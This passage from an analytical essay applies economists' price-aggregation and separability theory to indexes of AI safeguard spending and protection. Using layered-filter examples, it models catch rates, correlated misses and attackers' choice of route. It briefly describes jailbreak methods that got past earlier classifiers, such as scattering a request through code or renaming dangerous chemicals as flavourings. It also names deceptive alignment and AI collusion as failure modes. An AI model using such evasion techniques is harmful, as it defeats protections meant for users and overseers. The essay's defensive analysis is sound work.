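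The condition has also failed in comparisons between places. *Testing Hicksian Separability Over Space* (Gibson and Kim, 2013) used the prices of two products in each of six food groups, surveyed in almost 1,600 Vietnamese communes. High-quality rice cost 40% more than low-quality rice on average, but the premium ranged from 19% to 83% between provinces. It was smaller in the north, which buys rice from the south, because shipping a kilo costs the same whatever its quality. Price ratios varied between places in all six food groups, so Hicks's condition failed in all six. Lewbel's weaker condition failed in every group except beef. So an index that works for one country over time may be unsuitable for comparing its provinces.

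Another objection is theoretical. Independence ensures that the averaged demands are consistent with one another, but it does not generally ensure that an economist using group indexes will estimate the same responses to prices as one using every individual price. Many demand models multiply log prices together, so the part that the index leaves out contains terms such as $R\rho$. Even if $\rho$ is independent of $R$, their product moves with $R$ unless $\rho$ is zero on average. No such products arise in the homothetic translog model, a special case where each good's budget share is a weighted sum of log prices and does not depend on income, so independence does ensure matching estimates there.

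### One total or several sub-indexes

Farm statistics offer the best evidence on how far aggregation can go, because agricultural economists often combine everything a country's farms produce into a single output. In *Aggregation without Separability*, an early conference paper, Lin, Davis and Shumway examined prices for 68 American products from 1949 to 1991 and 52 Mexican ones from 1966 to 1991. Earlier tests of separability had not justified using fewer than 11 categories in either country. By accepting any group that passed either those tests or Lewbel's, the economists could reduce the number to four in the United States and five in Mexico. The American categories were livestock with feed and food grains; vegetables; fruits and nuts; and oilseeds with other field crops. The economists found no support for combining all products into one output in either country.

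The published version, a journal article of the same title, allows more aggregation. Davis, Lin and Shumway (2000) found that two categories could be enough in each country. In the United States, these were crops and livestock. They described the evidence for a single total as ambiguous, and it came only from Lewbel's condition.

Liu and Shumway then used a stricter procedure, which compared every relative price with every group index, on data from 11 western American states. They rejected livestock and crops as groups in nine states each. Of 33 groups of farm inputs (labour, capital and materials), they clearly rejected only one, although six results were ambiguous. This contrast is mildly encouraging for an index of what a developer spends on safeguards, and less so for an index of what the safeguards achieve, but farms are only loosely comparable to AI developers.

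These studies suggest that several sub-indexes may be valid where one total is not. This is because the relative prices of crops can stay independent of the general level of crop prices even while crops as a whole become systematically more expensive or cheaper relative to livestock. Separate sub-indexes for crops and livestock show this shift, which a combined total hides.

Smaller groups can also fail. When Liu and Shumway divided Washington State's farm output into six groups, dairy and "other crops" passed, but grain failed, although it contained only five products. Shumway and Davis reviewed a wider set of studies, most of which tested separability. Economists rejected a single index of all outputs in 64% of 61 data sets, and indexes of some outputs in 58% of more than 550 tests. Each sub-index therefore needs its own test. Shumway and Davis also found that groups that pass can still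 lead to mistaken conclusions, though these errors were small compared with those from choosing the wrong formula for demand or ignoring drift in the data.

#### Overlapping groups

Some goods do not fit neatly into one group. Lewbel (1996), in *Relaxing Hicks-Leontief price aggregation by allowing overlapping groups of goods*, shows that relative prices can vary much more if a good may belong to several groups, whatever consumers' tastes. Blundell and Robin (2000), in *Latent Separability*, instead derive overlapping groups from assumptions about tastes, and identify each group by goods that belong only to it.

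A café that charges exactly what its dishes cost to make shows how overlapping groups can work. A soup takes 0.1 hours of labour and 0.5 kilos of ingredients, and a cake takes 0.2 hours and 0.2 kilos. At a wage of €20 an hour and €4 per kilo, a soup costs €4 and a cake €4.80. If the wage rises to €30, they cost €5 and €6.80, so their relative price changes and Hicks's condition fails for the menu as a whole. But each price is still a sum of two parts,

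$$p_i = \theta a_i + \varphi b_i,$$

where $\theta$ is the wage, $\varphi$ (phi) is the price of ingredients, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the fixed amounts of each in dish $i$. A customer who orders $x_i$ portions of each dish pays

$$\sum_i p_i x_i = \theta \sum_i a_i x_i + \varphi \sum_i b_i x_i.$$

Ten soups and five cakes take 2 hours of labour and 6 kilos of ingredients, and cost €64 before the wage rise and €84 after it. The customer can first decide on total hours and kilos, then choose the best dishes that use those amounts, much as Hicks's household first sets aside money and then goes shopping. These two totals are enough for any number of dishes on the menu, but no single total would be.

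Safeguards might fit this pattern better than Hicks's original one. If each unit of filtering, monitoring and human review used fixed amounts of staff time and computing power, a developer could plan with one total for each input, even if wages and the price of computing changed at different rates.

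## What counts as the price of a safety measure

An AI developer can look up what an hour of computing costs or what a reviewer earns, but "the price of jailbreak resistance" could mean several things, and Hicks's theorem is about only one of them.

### Three readings of "price"

In the literal sense, the price of a mitigation is whatever the developer gives up for one more unit of it. This includes money for wages and computing power, and may also include delays for users or harmless requests that the system wrongly refuses. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses the related term "safety tax" for the extra cost of deploying a system aligned with human values instead of an equivalent unaligned one.

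People also use "price" for a trade-off rate, such as the amount of extra filtering needed to keep expected harm unchanged after losing one hour of human review. This rate depends on the safeguards' effects, not their cost. Finally, the weights in an index can serve as its "prices", although nobody pays them.

The relative cost of two safety measures, the relative harm they prevent and their relative weight in an index can all differ. Suppose one unit of filtering costs as much as two units of refusal training, prevents as much harm as three, and counts the same as one in a published index. A developer that wants to reduce harm should move money into filtering, which prevents more harm per dollar, while one that wants to raise its index should move money into training, which raises the index by the same amount at half the cost.

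Hicks's theorem requires only that relative costs stay fixed. The trade-off rate may vary, and it usually equals the relative cost only at the developer's best choice. In the example, the developer gains by buying more filtering until one more unit prevents only as much harm as two more units of training.

It may seem more natural to apply the fixed-relative-price condition to trade-off rates, since they describe safety more directly than costs do. But that would be a much stronger assumption. Let $H(x_1, \dots, x_n)$ be the expected harm when the developer uses the amounts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of its mitigations. The trade-off rate between two of them is the ratio of their effects on $H$. If all these ratios are the same at every combination of amounts, there are fixed numbers $w_i$ such that

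$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial x_i} = \lambda(x)\, w_i,$$

where only the common factor $\lambda$ can vary. Now change the amounts gradually in any way that keeps the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i x_i$ the same. The change in harm at each step is

$$\sum_i \frac{\partial H}{\partial x_i}\,dx_i = \lambda(x) \sum_i w_i\, dx_i = 0,$$

so harm depends on the weighted sum alone. Every combination with the same sum would then be equally safe, including one that drops human review entirely and replaces it with enough filtering. Hicks's theorem has no such implication.

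### Safeguards that need each other

The example of the buyer of pancakes, syrup and apples also works for a developer, with the same numbers. Pancakes stand for human review, syrup for automated flags that a reviewer has to check before anyone acts on them, and apples for refusal training. Flags are worthless if nobody reads them, while refusal training works without reviewers. The developer has €11 million, and a unit of review costs €1 million. Flags and refusal training form the bundle because they run on the same rented chips, so their costs rise and fall together.

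With 5 units of review, 5 of flags and 1 of training, one more unit of flags prevents as much harm as one more unit of training. With 20 units of review instead of 5, one more unit of flags would prevent as much harm as two more units of training. A weighted sum with fixed weights could not represent this strong interaction in benefits. Yet if the rent for chips quadruples, the developer can still plan with one number for the bundle and correctly keep 5 units of review. As in Carter's proof, the plan for the composite already accounts for the interaction.

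Evidence that two safeguards overlap, or that one is useless without the other, therefore counts against using a weighted sum of safeguards to measure how well protected a system is, but not against using a composite for a developer's own budget. These two uses are easy to confuse because both produce a single number from the same list of safeguards.

### The premises, tested on mitigations

The theorem requires one decision-maker with a stable objective who divides the bundle's money well. Each unit of a mitigation must cost the same however many the developer buys, and relative costs must stay fixed across the situations being compared. The amounts of each mitigation must also be measurable.

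#### One decision-maker who spends well

Economists have tested whether a household behaves like a single decision-maker. If it does, its purchases should not depend on which spouse controls the money. Pollak (1999), in *Notes on Time Use*, reports that they do depend on it, which is evidence against the single decision-maker model. A developer could run a similar test by moving money between its safety and product teams' budgets and checking whether the company still buys the same safeguards.

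Spending well also requires knowing what each safeguard does. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 defenses against jailbreaks on six small open models. Without any defense, Llama-3.1-8B answered 7.5% of a set of unsafe requests. Three of the defenses made it answer more. The worst, in which the model paraphrases the request before answering, raised the share to 31.5%. If a developer bought this defense based on its description, its model would become less safe, but the composite would still count the money as spending on safeguards.

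#### A constant cost per unit

The theorem's premise that unit price doesn't depend on quantity looks reasonable for the day-to-day operation of a given classifier, because screening one more conversation costs about as much as screening the last one. But a classifier also needs training data and testing before it screens anything, and these cost the same for a thousand conversations as for a billion. They therefore act like a bulk discount, which the theorem excludes. They matter less once the developer has paid them and is planning only next month's operations.

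Diminishing returns, by contrast, do not violate the premise. In one case Jensen and colleagues consider, safety grows with the square root of the computing power spent on it, so doubling safety takes four times as much computing power. If the good is computing power, its price per hour is still constant, and the diminishing returns are part of the objective.

The premise does fail when the cost of one safeguard depends on another. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe such a case at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A constitutional classifier is a model trained to detect harmful content from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. In one version of the system, a cheap classifier screens every conversation and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a classifier that costs three times as much. If the expensive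 classifier costs 1 per conversation, the combined cost is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43.$$

The two classifiers would cost $\tfrac{1}{3}$ and 1 per conversation if each were used separately on all traffic. A composite with these prices as weights would put the pair at 1.33, about three times its actual cost. The expensive classifier has no single price to use as a weight, because adding it costs 1 per conversation if the developer has no cheap one and 0.10 if it does, and the second figure changes whenever someone adjusts the cheap classifier's threshold for raising an alarm.

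Safeguards also interact in how many harmless requests they cause a system to refuse. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, gave 100 harmless prompts to Vicuna-7B, a small open model, with various combinations of seven safeguards. The model alone refused 8. With a guard model, a separate classifier that judges requests and answers, as the only safeguard, the system refused 26. With the other six safeguards it refused 82, and adding the guard model raised the number to 83. The guard model added 18 refusals when it was the first safeguard and 1 when it was the last.

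In the same experiment, adding up the separate results also gave too low a total. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the seven safeguards one at a time, 60 of the prompts were refused by at least one of them. The full set refused those 60 and 23 more. They attribute the extra refusals mainly to two safeguards that change how the model generates its answer. One adds instructions that encourage refusal, and the other takes a vote over scrambled copies of the prompt. Few companies would deploy a system that refuses 83% of harmless requests, so the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial products. But a developer cannot assume that the unwanted refusals from separate safeguards add up to the total for the full set, or know whether the sum will be too high or too low.

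Choosing different goods can avoid this problem. The firm in Diewert's version of the theorem buys inputs at given prices and may combine them in almost any way. If the goods are hours of computing and hours of staff time, the arrangement of the two classifiers is part of the firm's technology, and their interaction is no longer a problem. The theorem then requires the price of computing to stay in fixed proportion to wages. Similarly, a developer can treat wrongly refused requests as a harm to minimize instead of a cost, so the interaction between refusals becomes an interaction in benefits. Both changes are legitimate, but the composite then measures the computing and labour that go into safeguards, and filters and monitors at fixed prices no longer form a single quantity of "safeguarding".

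#### Relative costs that stay fixed

Anthropic's classifiers also provide the clearest record of a changing cost. Anthropic's 2025 announcement of the method, *Constitutional Classifiers*, says that an early prototype resisted attacks well but refused too much and used a lot of computing power. The technical paper of the same name and year reports that the improved version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The researchers had reduced this overhead partly by building the classifiers from a smaller Claude model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the successor would add roughly 1% if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

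Cunningham and colleagues compare four versions of the system. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it draws sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| System | Computing overhead (last generation = 100) | User requests refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
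| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads questions and answers together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then expensive classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The probe in the last row is a simple calculation on numbers the protected model has already produced inside its network while writing its answer, so it adds almost no compute. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the compute-heavy classifier. This reduces the compute per conversation from 0.43 to about 0.055 in the units used above, which is the eightfold reduction between the last two rows.

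Computing overhead fell by 96.5% from the first row to the last. For relative costs to have stayed fixed, the cost of human review and of every other safeguard in the bundle would have had to fall by about as much, which is hard to believe of anything that depends on wages. The classifier's own costs did not move together either. Between the last two rows, computing fell to an eighth while refusals rose from 0.036% to 0.050%. (The overall fall in refusals depends on the starting point. Anthropic reports a drop of 87%, measured from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but measured from the 0.073% in the table the drop is 32%.)

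Methods can differ widely in cost even at a single date. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes similar work on Google's models, estimates that checking every conversation with a second model of comparable ability could double the cost of the service, while a probe adds only a small calculation. But probes trained on short texts failed on long ones, so a conversation screened by a probe is not always equivalent to one screened by a model.

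Relative costs also vary between models. Zhang and colleagues measured how much each defense reduced accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems. On Llama, PriorityGoal, which adds a safety instruction to the prompt, cut accuracy from 81% to 8%, while Self-Defend, which has the model examine the request before answering, did not reduce it. On Mistral-7B, PriorityGoal reduced accuracy by 7 points and Self-Defend by 54. Because the order of the two defenses reversed, a developer that replaces its model can't assume the old cost ratios still apply.

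Diewert shows that small departures from fixed proportions may be tolerable. An economist can still estimate the firm's technology without bias, up to a scaling factor, if relative prices vary randomly around constant values and the model of that technology is flexible. The classifier's cost instead fell a long way in about a year because researchers were trying to reduce it. The probe was also a new component with no earlier price, and Diewert counts new goods among the hardest problems in measuring capital.

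A large change in relative cost may cause only a small loss. Suppose flags in the example above become 96.5% cheaper while refusal training costs the same as before. The developer should now buy 5.48 units of review instead of 5. If it keeps planning with the old composite, it buys 5, which is equivalent to losing only 0.4% of its budget, provided it divides the rest of the money well. If it also keeps dividing money between flags and training as before, the loss is about 6%. These losses depend on an invented objective, but they suggest that a developer with an outdated index may lose more by keeping the old split within the bundle than by spending the wrong total on it.

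#### A stable objective

A developer's objective assigns a value to each combination of mitigations, and that value depends on what attackers do. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past the previous generation of classifiers by scattering a harmful request through computer code, or by having the model refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings. After such a discovery, the old screening costs as much as before but prevents less harm. The developer's function $W$, which ranks combinations of the composite and everything else, is out of date even if the prices have stayed in proportion to one another. The developer can work out a new $W$ and continue to plan with one number, but the same quantity of the composite provides less protection than it did before the discovery.

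#### Amounts that can be measured

Hours of review and numbers of screened conversations are easy to count. Refusal training has no obvious unit, though the computing power it uses may serve as one. Combining such different quantities into one price is harder. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter called PPL that blocks statistically improbable text. It uses very little computing power, but with it Llama refused 42.9% of ordinary harmless requests outright, compared with 1.6% without a defense. SmoothLLM, which runs several altered copies of each request, left refusals at 1.6% but increased delay and energy use by more than 400%.

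Which of these defenses is more expensive depends on how much a refused request matters compared with a slow answer. No market sets this exchange rate, and it probably differs between a customer service line and a tool that works overnight. A change in the rate changes the relative price of the two defenses, even if their technical performance stays the same. A developer could avoid the conversion by keeping separate totals for computing power and refusals, as the café's customer did with labour and ingredients. But this works only if the refusals from different safeguards add up, and they did not in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment.

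### Evaluation scores have no budget line

The same premises fit evaluations less well. The proof of Hicks's theorem starts from a budget line, the boundary between what a buyer can and cannot afford. Evaluation scores have no budget line because nobody buys them point by point.

One could try to define a price as the cost of raising a score by one point. Economists have tried something similar with households, which buy food and cleaning products but want meals and a clean home. Pollak explains that the implicit price of a meal doesn't depend on the household's tastes when producing twice as much takes exactly twice the inputs and no activity produces two things at once. If either condition fails, households with the same equipment and skills but different tastes can face different implicit prices. In an earlier critique that he quotes, Pollak and Michael Wachter called such price differences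 "a reflection of differences in tastes, not differences in opportunities".

Safety scores are likely to violate both conditions. Refusal training can raise a jailbreak score while lowering the score on harmless requests. Further improvements also tend to become harder, which is enough by itself to make relative prices depend on developers' preferences. Suppose two developers have the same technology and €100,000 each, and that raising either of two scores by $n$ points costs $n^2$ thousand euros. One developer cares more about jailbreaks and gains 8 points there and 6 on truthfulness, which uses the whole budget (64 + 36 = 100). The other gains 6 and 8. At these levels, a further small gain on jailbreaks costs 1.33 times as much as one on truthfulness for the first developer, but only 0.75 times as much for the second.

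Safety measures therefore have no independent relative cost that could stay fixed. If a developer changed its priorities, the implicit prices would change too, even if wages, chips and technology stayed the same. Even with a stable objective, the implicit prices would change whenever the developer had a larger budget for mitigations whose returns were uneven.

A one-point gain on an evaluation can mean different things at different levels, even though measurement appears to be the premise that evaluations meet best, since every test yields a number. Raising the share of resisted attacks from 50% to 51% removes one in 50 successful attacks, while raising it from 98% to 99% removes half of them.

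An evaluator can buy tests. The final version of Anthropic's classifiers went through about 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, and a company could budget for such hours alongside automated tests and outside audits. If the relative prices of these tests stayed fixed, Hicks's theorem would justify combining them into a composite of testing effort. That composite would measure how much testing the company had bought, regardless of the results. A composite of test scores needs another justification, such as separability.

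### Equal spending by two developers

The example of two towns showed that the composite cannot rank buyers who face different prices. Even at the same prices, developers who spend the same amount can get different levels of safety because their technology differs.

The same safeguard can have opposite effects on different models. Zhang and colleagues found that the PriorityGoal defense cut the share of unsafe requests that DeepSeek-V2-Lite answered from 18.1% to 7.5%, the best result of any defense on that model, but raised Llama's share from 7.5% to 25.6%. If one company paid to use this defense on DeepSeek-V2-Lite and another paid to use it on Llama, both would report the same mitigation, and perhaps similar costs, even though it made Llama less safe.

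Capability matters as well. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, a developer's safety is

$$s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta},$$

where $X_s$ is the computing power it spends on safety, $A$ is how productively it uses that computing, and $p$ is the performance of its system. The exponent $\alpha$ describes how safety grows with spending, and $\theta$ how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. The quantity $s$ gives the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so the probability of avoiding one is $s/(1+s)$.

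Take $A = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\theta = 1$, and let two developers each spend 100 units of computing on safety. The first has a performance of 1, so its $s$ is 10 and its risk of causing a disaster is 9%. The second has a performance of 2, so its $s$ is 5 and its risk is 17%. The second developer would have to spend 400 units to be as safe as the first. These values are illustrative, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that much less research exists on how safety grows with computing power than on how performance does. They also allow $\theta$ to be zero or negative, as it might be for self-driving cars, which customers are unlikely to buy unless they are safe. But spending would reliably indicate relative safety only if the developers also had similar productivity and performance, or if those differences happened to cancel out.

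Adding up spending across a whole industry requires further conditions. Shumway and Davis explain that, even when firms share the same technology, simple sums over firms are certain to be consistent in the long run only if every firm produces the same amount and doubling its inputs would double its output. They found two studies that tested whether farm data from different states could be combined, and both rejected combining them, even for pairs of states.

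Spending can also be a misleading measure of safety within a single developer. The final version of Anthropic's classifiers used 96.5% less compute than the previous generation, and testers found high-risk vulnerabilities in it about a quarter as often. A regulator who judged the two by running cost would have preferred the older, less secure version.

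## Aggregators for safeguards that work in layers

Safety results have no prices, so a composite of them needs a justification other than Hicks's theorem. Separability provides one by restricting the decision-maker's objective instead of how prices move. If a bundle is separable from everything else in the objective, one number can represent it at any prices, or without prices. The objective for safeguards is usually to keep expected harm low, so the form of the index depends on how the safeguards combine to prevent harm.

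### Separable objectives

Wassily Leontief and M. Sono (writing in Japanese) conceived the idea independently in the 1940s. *Budgeting, Decentralization, and Aggregation* (Blackorby, Primont and Russell, 1975) describes how Robert Strotz and W. M. Gorman later applied it to household budgets, and credits Gérard Debreu with results on the mathematical forms it implies.

Suppose that an objective $U$ depends on many goods, sorted into $m$ groups, and let $X^r$ be the list of quantities in group $r$. The group is separable from an outside good $k$ if, for every pair of goods $i$ and $j$ in the group,

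$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_k}\left(\frac{\partial U/\partial x_i}{\partial U/\partial x_j}\right) = 0.$$

The fraction in brackets is the trade-off rate between $i$ and $j$, so the condition is that this rate stays the same when the quantity of $k$ changes. An objective is *weakly separable* if every group is separable from all the goods in the other groups. It can then be written as

$$U = F\big(f^1(X^1), \dots, f^m(X^m)\big),$$

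where $F$ increases in each of its arguments. Each $f^r$ is an index of its group. Anyone who knows its value can work out $U$ without knowing the individual quantities in that group.

*Strong separability* applies the same condition to every combination of groups. If there are at least three groups, the objective then has the additive form

$$U = F\big(f^1(X^1) + \dots + f^m(X^m)\big).$$

Consider a household that buys food, transport and entertainment. Strong separability requires, among other things, that its trade-off rate between bread and train tickets does not depend on how many cinema tickets it has. A household that takes the train to the cinema would probably violate this requirement, but its objective could still be weakly separable. (With only two groups there is no third group to affect the trade-off between them, so strong separability adds nothing to weak separability and does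 not guarantee the additive form.)

Blackorby, Primont and Russell report that the spending within each group can be delegated if and only if the groups are weakly separable. The person who buys the food then needs to know only food prices and the food budget. Someone still has to set that budget, which would be easier with a price index and a quantity index for food that always multiply to the amount spent. *Homothetic Separability and Consumer Budgeting* (Blackorby, Nissen and colleagues, 1970) gives a procedure for setting such budgets and shows that it is consistent only if the objective is separable into homothetic parts. A group is homothetic if the trade-off rates between its goods depend only on their proportions, so that doubling the group's budget at the same prices doubles the amount bought of each good.

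The buyer of pancakes, syrup and apples had no index of this kind, because the rate at which she would trade syrup for apples depended on how many pancakes she had. Suppose instead that she values syrup and apples as $\sqrt{x_2x_3}$, however many pancakes she has. She then spends half the group's money on each, and the group's exact price index is $2\sqrt{p_2p_3}$. The index is 4 when syrup costs €4 and apples cost €1, and also when both cost €2, so €6 gives her a value of 1.5 in either case. The relative price differs by a factor of four between the two cases, which violates Hicks's condition, but she can still plan with one price and one quantity.

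### Layers in a row

Many safeguards work in sequence. A filter screens a request, a monitor reads the model's answer, a human reviewer checks whatever looks suspicious, and an attack succeeds only if all of them miss it. Let $e_i$ be the catch rate of layer $i$, the share of attacks it would stop by itself. If the layers miss attacks independently of one another, the expected harm is

$$H = A\,h\,(1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_n),$$

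where $A$ is the number of attacks and $h$ is the average harm from a successful one. Logarithms turn the product into a sum,

$$S = \sum_i -\log_{10}(1-e_i), \qquad H = A\,h\,10^{-S}.$$

$S$ is an exact index of the layers because expected harm depends on them only through $S$. Each additional unit of $S$ divides expected harm by ten. The average catch rate is not an exact index, since sets of layers with the same average can differ in expected harm.

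| Catch rates of the two layers | Average | $S$ | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.900 | 2.00 | 1.00% |
| 0.99 and 0.80 | 0.895 | 2.70 | 0.20% |
| 0.95 and 0.85 | 0.900 | 2.12 | 0.75% |

The first pair has a higher average than the second but lets through five times as many attacks. The third pair has the same average as the first but lets through a quarter fewer attacks.

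The layers interact strongly. Raising the first layer's catch rate from 0.90 to 0.95 stops another 5% of all attacks if it is the only layer, but only another 0.5% if a second layer already catches 90%. This doesn't prevent an exact index, because separability concerns the ratio between the effects of two layers, and a third layer changes both effects in the same proportion. The effect of a small improvement in layer $i$ is

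$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial e_i} = -\frac{H}{1-e_i},$$

so the trade-off rate between layers $i$ and $j$ is $(1-e_j)/(1-e_i)$, which contains no other layer. For the pair with catch rates of 0.99 and 0.80 the rate is 20, meaning that a small improvement in the first layer makes up for a loss about 20 times as large in the second. An average fixes this rate at 1, which is right only when the two layers are equally good.

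The index still ranks pairs correctly when attackers are persistent, but its scale changes. An attacker who makes 500 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once against the pair with 0.99 and 0.80, and a 99% chance against the pair with 0.90 and 0.90. If one success is enough to cause the harm, the first pair no longer reduces expected harm fivefold.

Putting measured catch rates directly into the formula can overstate a filter's contribution to $S$. If a filter stops all 300 attacks in a test, its measured catch rate is 1 and its contribution is infinite. But a filter that misses 1% of attacks would still have about a 5% chance of stopping all 300, so the result supports a contribution of about 2. This problem is easy to miss with an average, which barely changes when a catch rate goes from 0.99 to 1.

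An exact index of protection may also be poorly suited to setting budgets, because it need not be homothetic. Suppose a developer buys $x_1$ units of filtering at €1 million each and $x_2$ units of human review at €4 million each, and that the two layers let through fractions of $1/(1+x_1)$ and $1/(1+x_2)$. With €3 million, the developer should spend everything on filtering, but with €11 million it should spend €7 million on filtering and €4 million on review. Since the best proportions change with the budget, no price index and quantity index for the pair will always multiply to the amount spent. $S$ still measures how well protected the system is, but the developer needs the cost of each layer to decide how much to spend.

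### Routes an attacker can choose

Attackers do not always have to pass every safeguard. A company may offer a model through a chat website and a programming interface, each with its own protections. Suppose the website stops 99% of attacks and the interface stops 60%. If attacks always split evenly between the two, 20.5% succeed, and the average of the two catch rates is an exact index. The average should weight each rate by that route's share of attacks, multiplied by the harm a successful attack there would cause.

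If attackers can find out which route is weaker, they will all use the interface, and 40% of attacks will succeed. Expected harm is then

$$H = A\,h\,\big(1 - \min(e_1, \dots, e_n)\big),$$

where each $e_i$ is now the catch rate of a whole route. The exact index is the minimum. Improving the website's catch rate from 99% to 99.9% makes no difference, and no improvement there can compensate for a loss on the interface. (When successes on some routes cause more harm than on others, attackers who want to do the most damage will choose the route with the largest product of harm and miss rate, and the index must use that product.)

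The same reasoning applies to different methods of attack. K2-Horizon, for instance, did much worse on one prompt-injection test than its jailbreak average suggests. If a company's attackers could use either method, the prompt-injection result is probably the better guide.

Most real systems combine routes and layers, and the aggregators can be combined in the same way. Suppose the website has two independent layers that each catch 90% of attacks, so its $S$ is 2, while the interface has one layer that catches 95%, so its $S$ is 1.3. Informed attackers use the interface and succeed 5% of the time. Adding another independent layer that catches 90% of attacks to the website would raise its $S$ to 3 but stop none of these attacks. Adding it to the interface instead would raise the interface's $S$ to 2.3, and the website would become the weaker route, with 1% of attacks succeeding. An index that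 added up all the layers would rise by the same amount in both cases.

Attackers may know little about a system at first and then share what they find. An average could therefore be a reasonable index when a model is released but misleading a few months later, even if the catch rates have not changed.

### Misses that coincide

The formula for layers applies when their misses are independent. In that case, the pair with catch rates of 0.95 and 0.85 lets through 0.75% of attacks, which is better than the 1% for two independent layers at 0.90. But if the second layer also misses every attack that the first one misses, the pair lets through 5%, the same as the first layer alone. The individual catch rates are the same in both cases, so any index computed from them alone must give the same value, whatever its formula.

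Individual rates do set limits. Two layers together cannot let through more than the better one would alone, so the pair with 0.95 and 0.85 lets through between 0% and 5%, and the pair with 0.90 and 0.90 between 0% and 10%. To find the actual figure, a developer also has to know the correlation $\rho$ between the misses. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two miss rates, the share that gets through is

$$m_1m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

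If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, the share that both miss is 1% plus 9% times $\rho$, so a correlation of only 0.1 almost doubles the number of successful attacks. The comparison between the two pairs is even more sensitive to correlation. If the layers at 0.90 are independent, a correlation of about 0.03 between the layers at 0.95 and 0.85 cancels that pair's advantage. Few tests of individual safeguards would detect such a small correlation.

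Correlation can arise even when the layers have nothing to do with each other, because some attacks are harder to catch than others. Suppose half of all attacks are easy and each layer misses 2% of them, while the other half are hard and each layer misses 18%. Each layer then misses 10% overall. Within each half the misses are independent, but two layers together let through

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.02^2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.18^2) = 1.64\%$$

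instead of 1%. If attackers learn to use only the hard attacks, 3.24% get through. A separate index for each kind of attack would be exact in this example, although one index for the mixture would not be.

A simple fix is for the developer to measure each layer's miss rate only on attacks that got past all the earlier layers. The product of these rates is the exact overall miss rate, however strongly the layers are correlated. But each rate now depends on the earlier layers. The second layer in the pair above catches 85% of attacks when tested alone and 0% when tested behind the first. If the developer removes or replaces the first layer, it has to measure the second one again.

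#### Common causes

When several components fail at once for the same reason, reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure. The tsunami that struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011 disabled nearly all its emergency diesel generators. Having many generators was good protection against mechanical faults, which would have stopped them one at a time, but poor protection against a flood. Similarly, a filter and a monitor trained on the same known attacks might both miss a new kind.

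Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate two extreme cases for AI safety. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together with a probability of one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, that probability is 10%, and the other nine techniques add no protection beyond the first.

A simple common-cause model covers the cases in between. Let $c$ be the probability of an event that defeats every layer, and let $r$ be the probability that a layer fails when no such event occurs. The probability that all $n$ layers fail is

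$$c + (1-c)\,r^n.$$

If $c$ is 1% and $r$ is 1/11, each layer still fails 10% of the time. The probability that all layers fail is 1.82% with two layers, 1.07% with three, and 1.00% with ten. Going from three layers to ten raises $S$ from 3 to 10, which would mean a ten-million-fold improvement if the failures were independent, but the actual improvement is about 7%. Reducing the common cause from 1% to 0.5% would lower the probability of failure far more than adding those seven layers.

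Shared failures also change which safeguard is worth adding. Suppose an existing layer misses 10% of attacks. Adding a layer that misses only 5%, all of which the first also misses, would let 5% through. Adding a less reliable layer that misses 20%, independently of the first, would let 2% through. Dung and Mai similarly think research should often favour techniques that fail in different circumstances over more reliable ones that fail together.

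To see which techniques these might be, they assessed seven ways of making a model safe against seven conditions that could defeat them. The conditions include a sudden jump in capability, collusion between AI systems, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. Three of the techniques fit easily into current training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they rate highly. A second technique is a variant that uses ratings from another AI model instead. In the third, weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions.

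Representation engineering and debate share far fewer failure conditions. Representation engineering alters how a model internally represents concepts such as honesty, and debate trains models to argue against each other before a human judge. According to Dung and Mai, only one of the seven conditions makes both fail, namely that a model behaves well in training but generalizes dangerously to new situations.

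Their assessment illustrates why scoring each technique separately is not enough. They list five clear weaknesses each for human feedback and debate, plus an uncertain sixth for debate because of its cost. A count of weaknesses would slightly favour human feedback. But a developer that already uses representation engineering gains more from adding debate, which shares one weakness with representation engineering, while human feedback shares two.

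The assessment is not a measurement, and Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory and uncertain. Two techniques that share a weakness might both fail under some condition, but the correlation between their failures could still be low if that condition is rare or often harmless. Dung and Mai also left monitoring and access controls out of the comparison, so it doesn't estimate how often a filter would catch what training had failed to prevent. The assessment is still a good reason to doubt that failures are independent, and without independence the sum of logarithms is only a guess about the whole system.

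### Capability changes the trade-offs

Separability requires that variables outside the bundle not affect the trade-off rates inside it. For safeguards, the most important outside variable is probably the capability of the model they protect.

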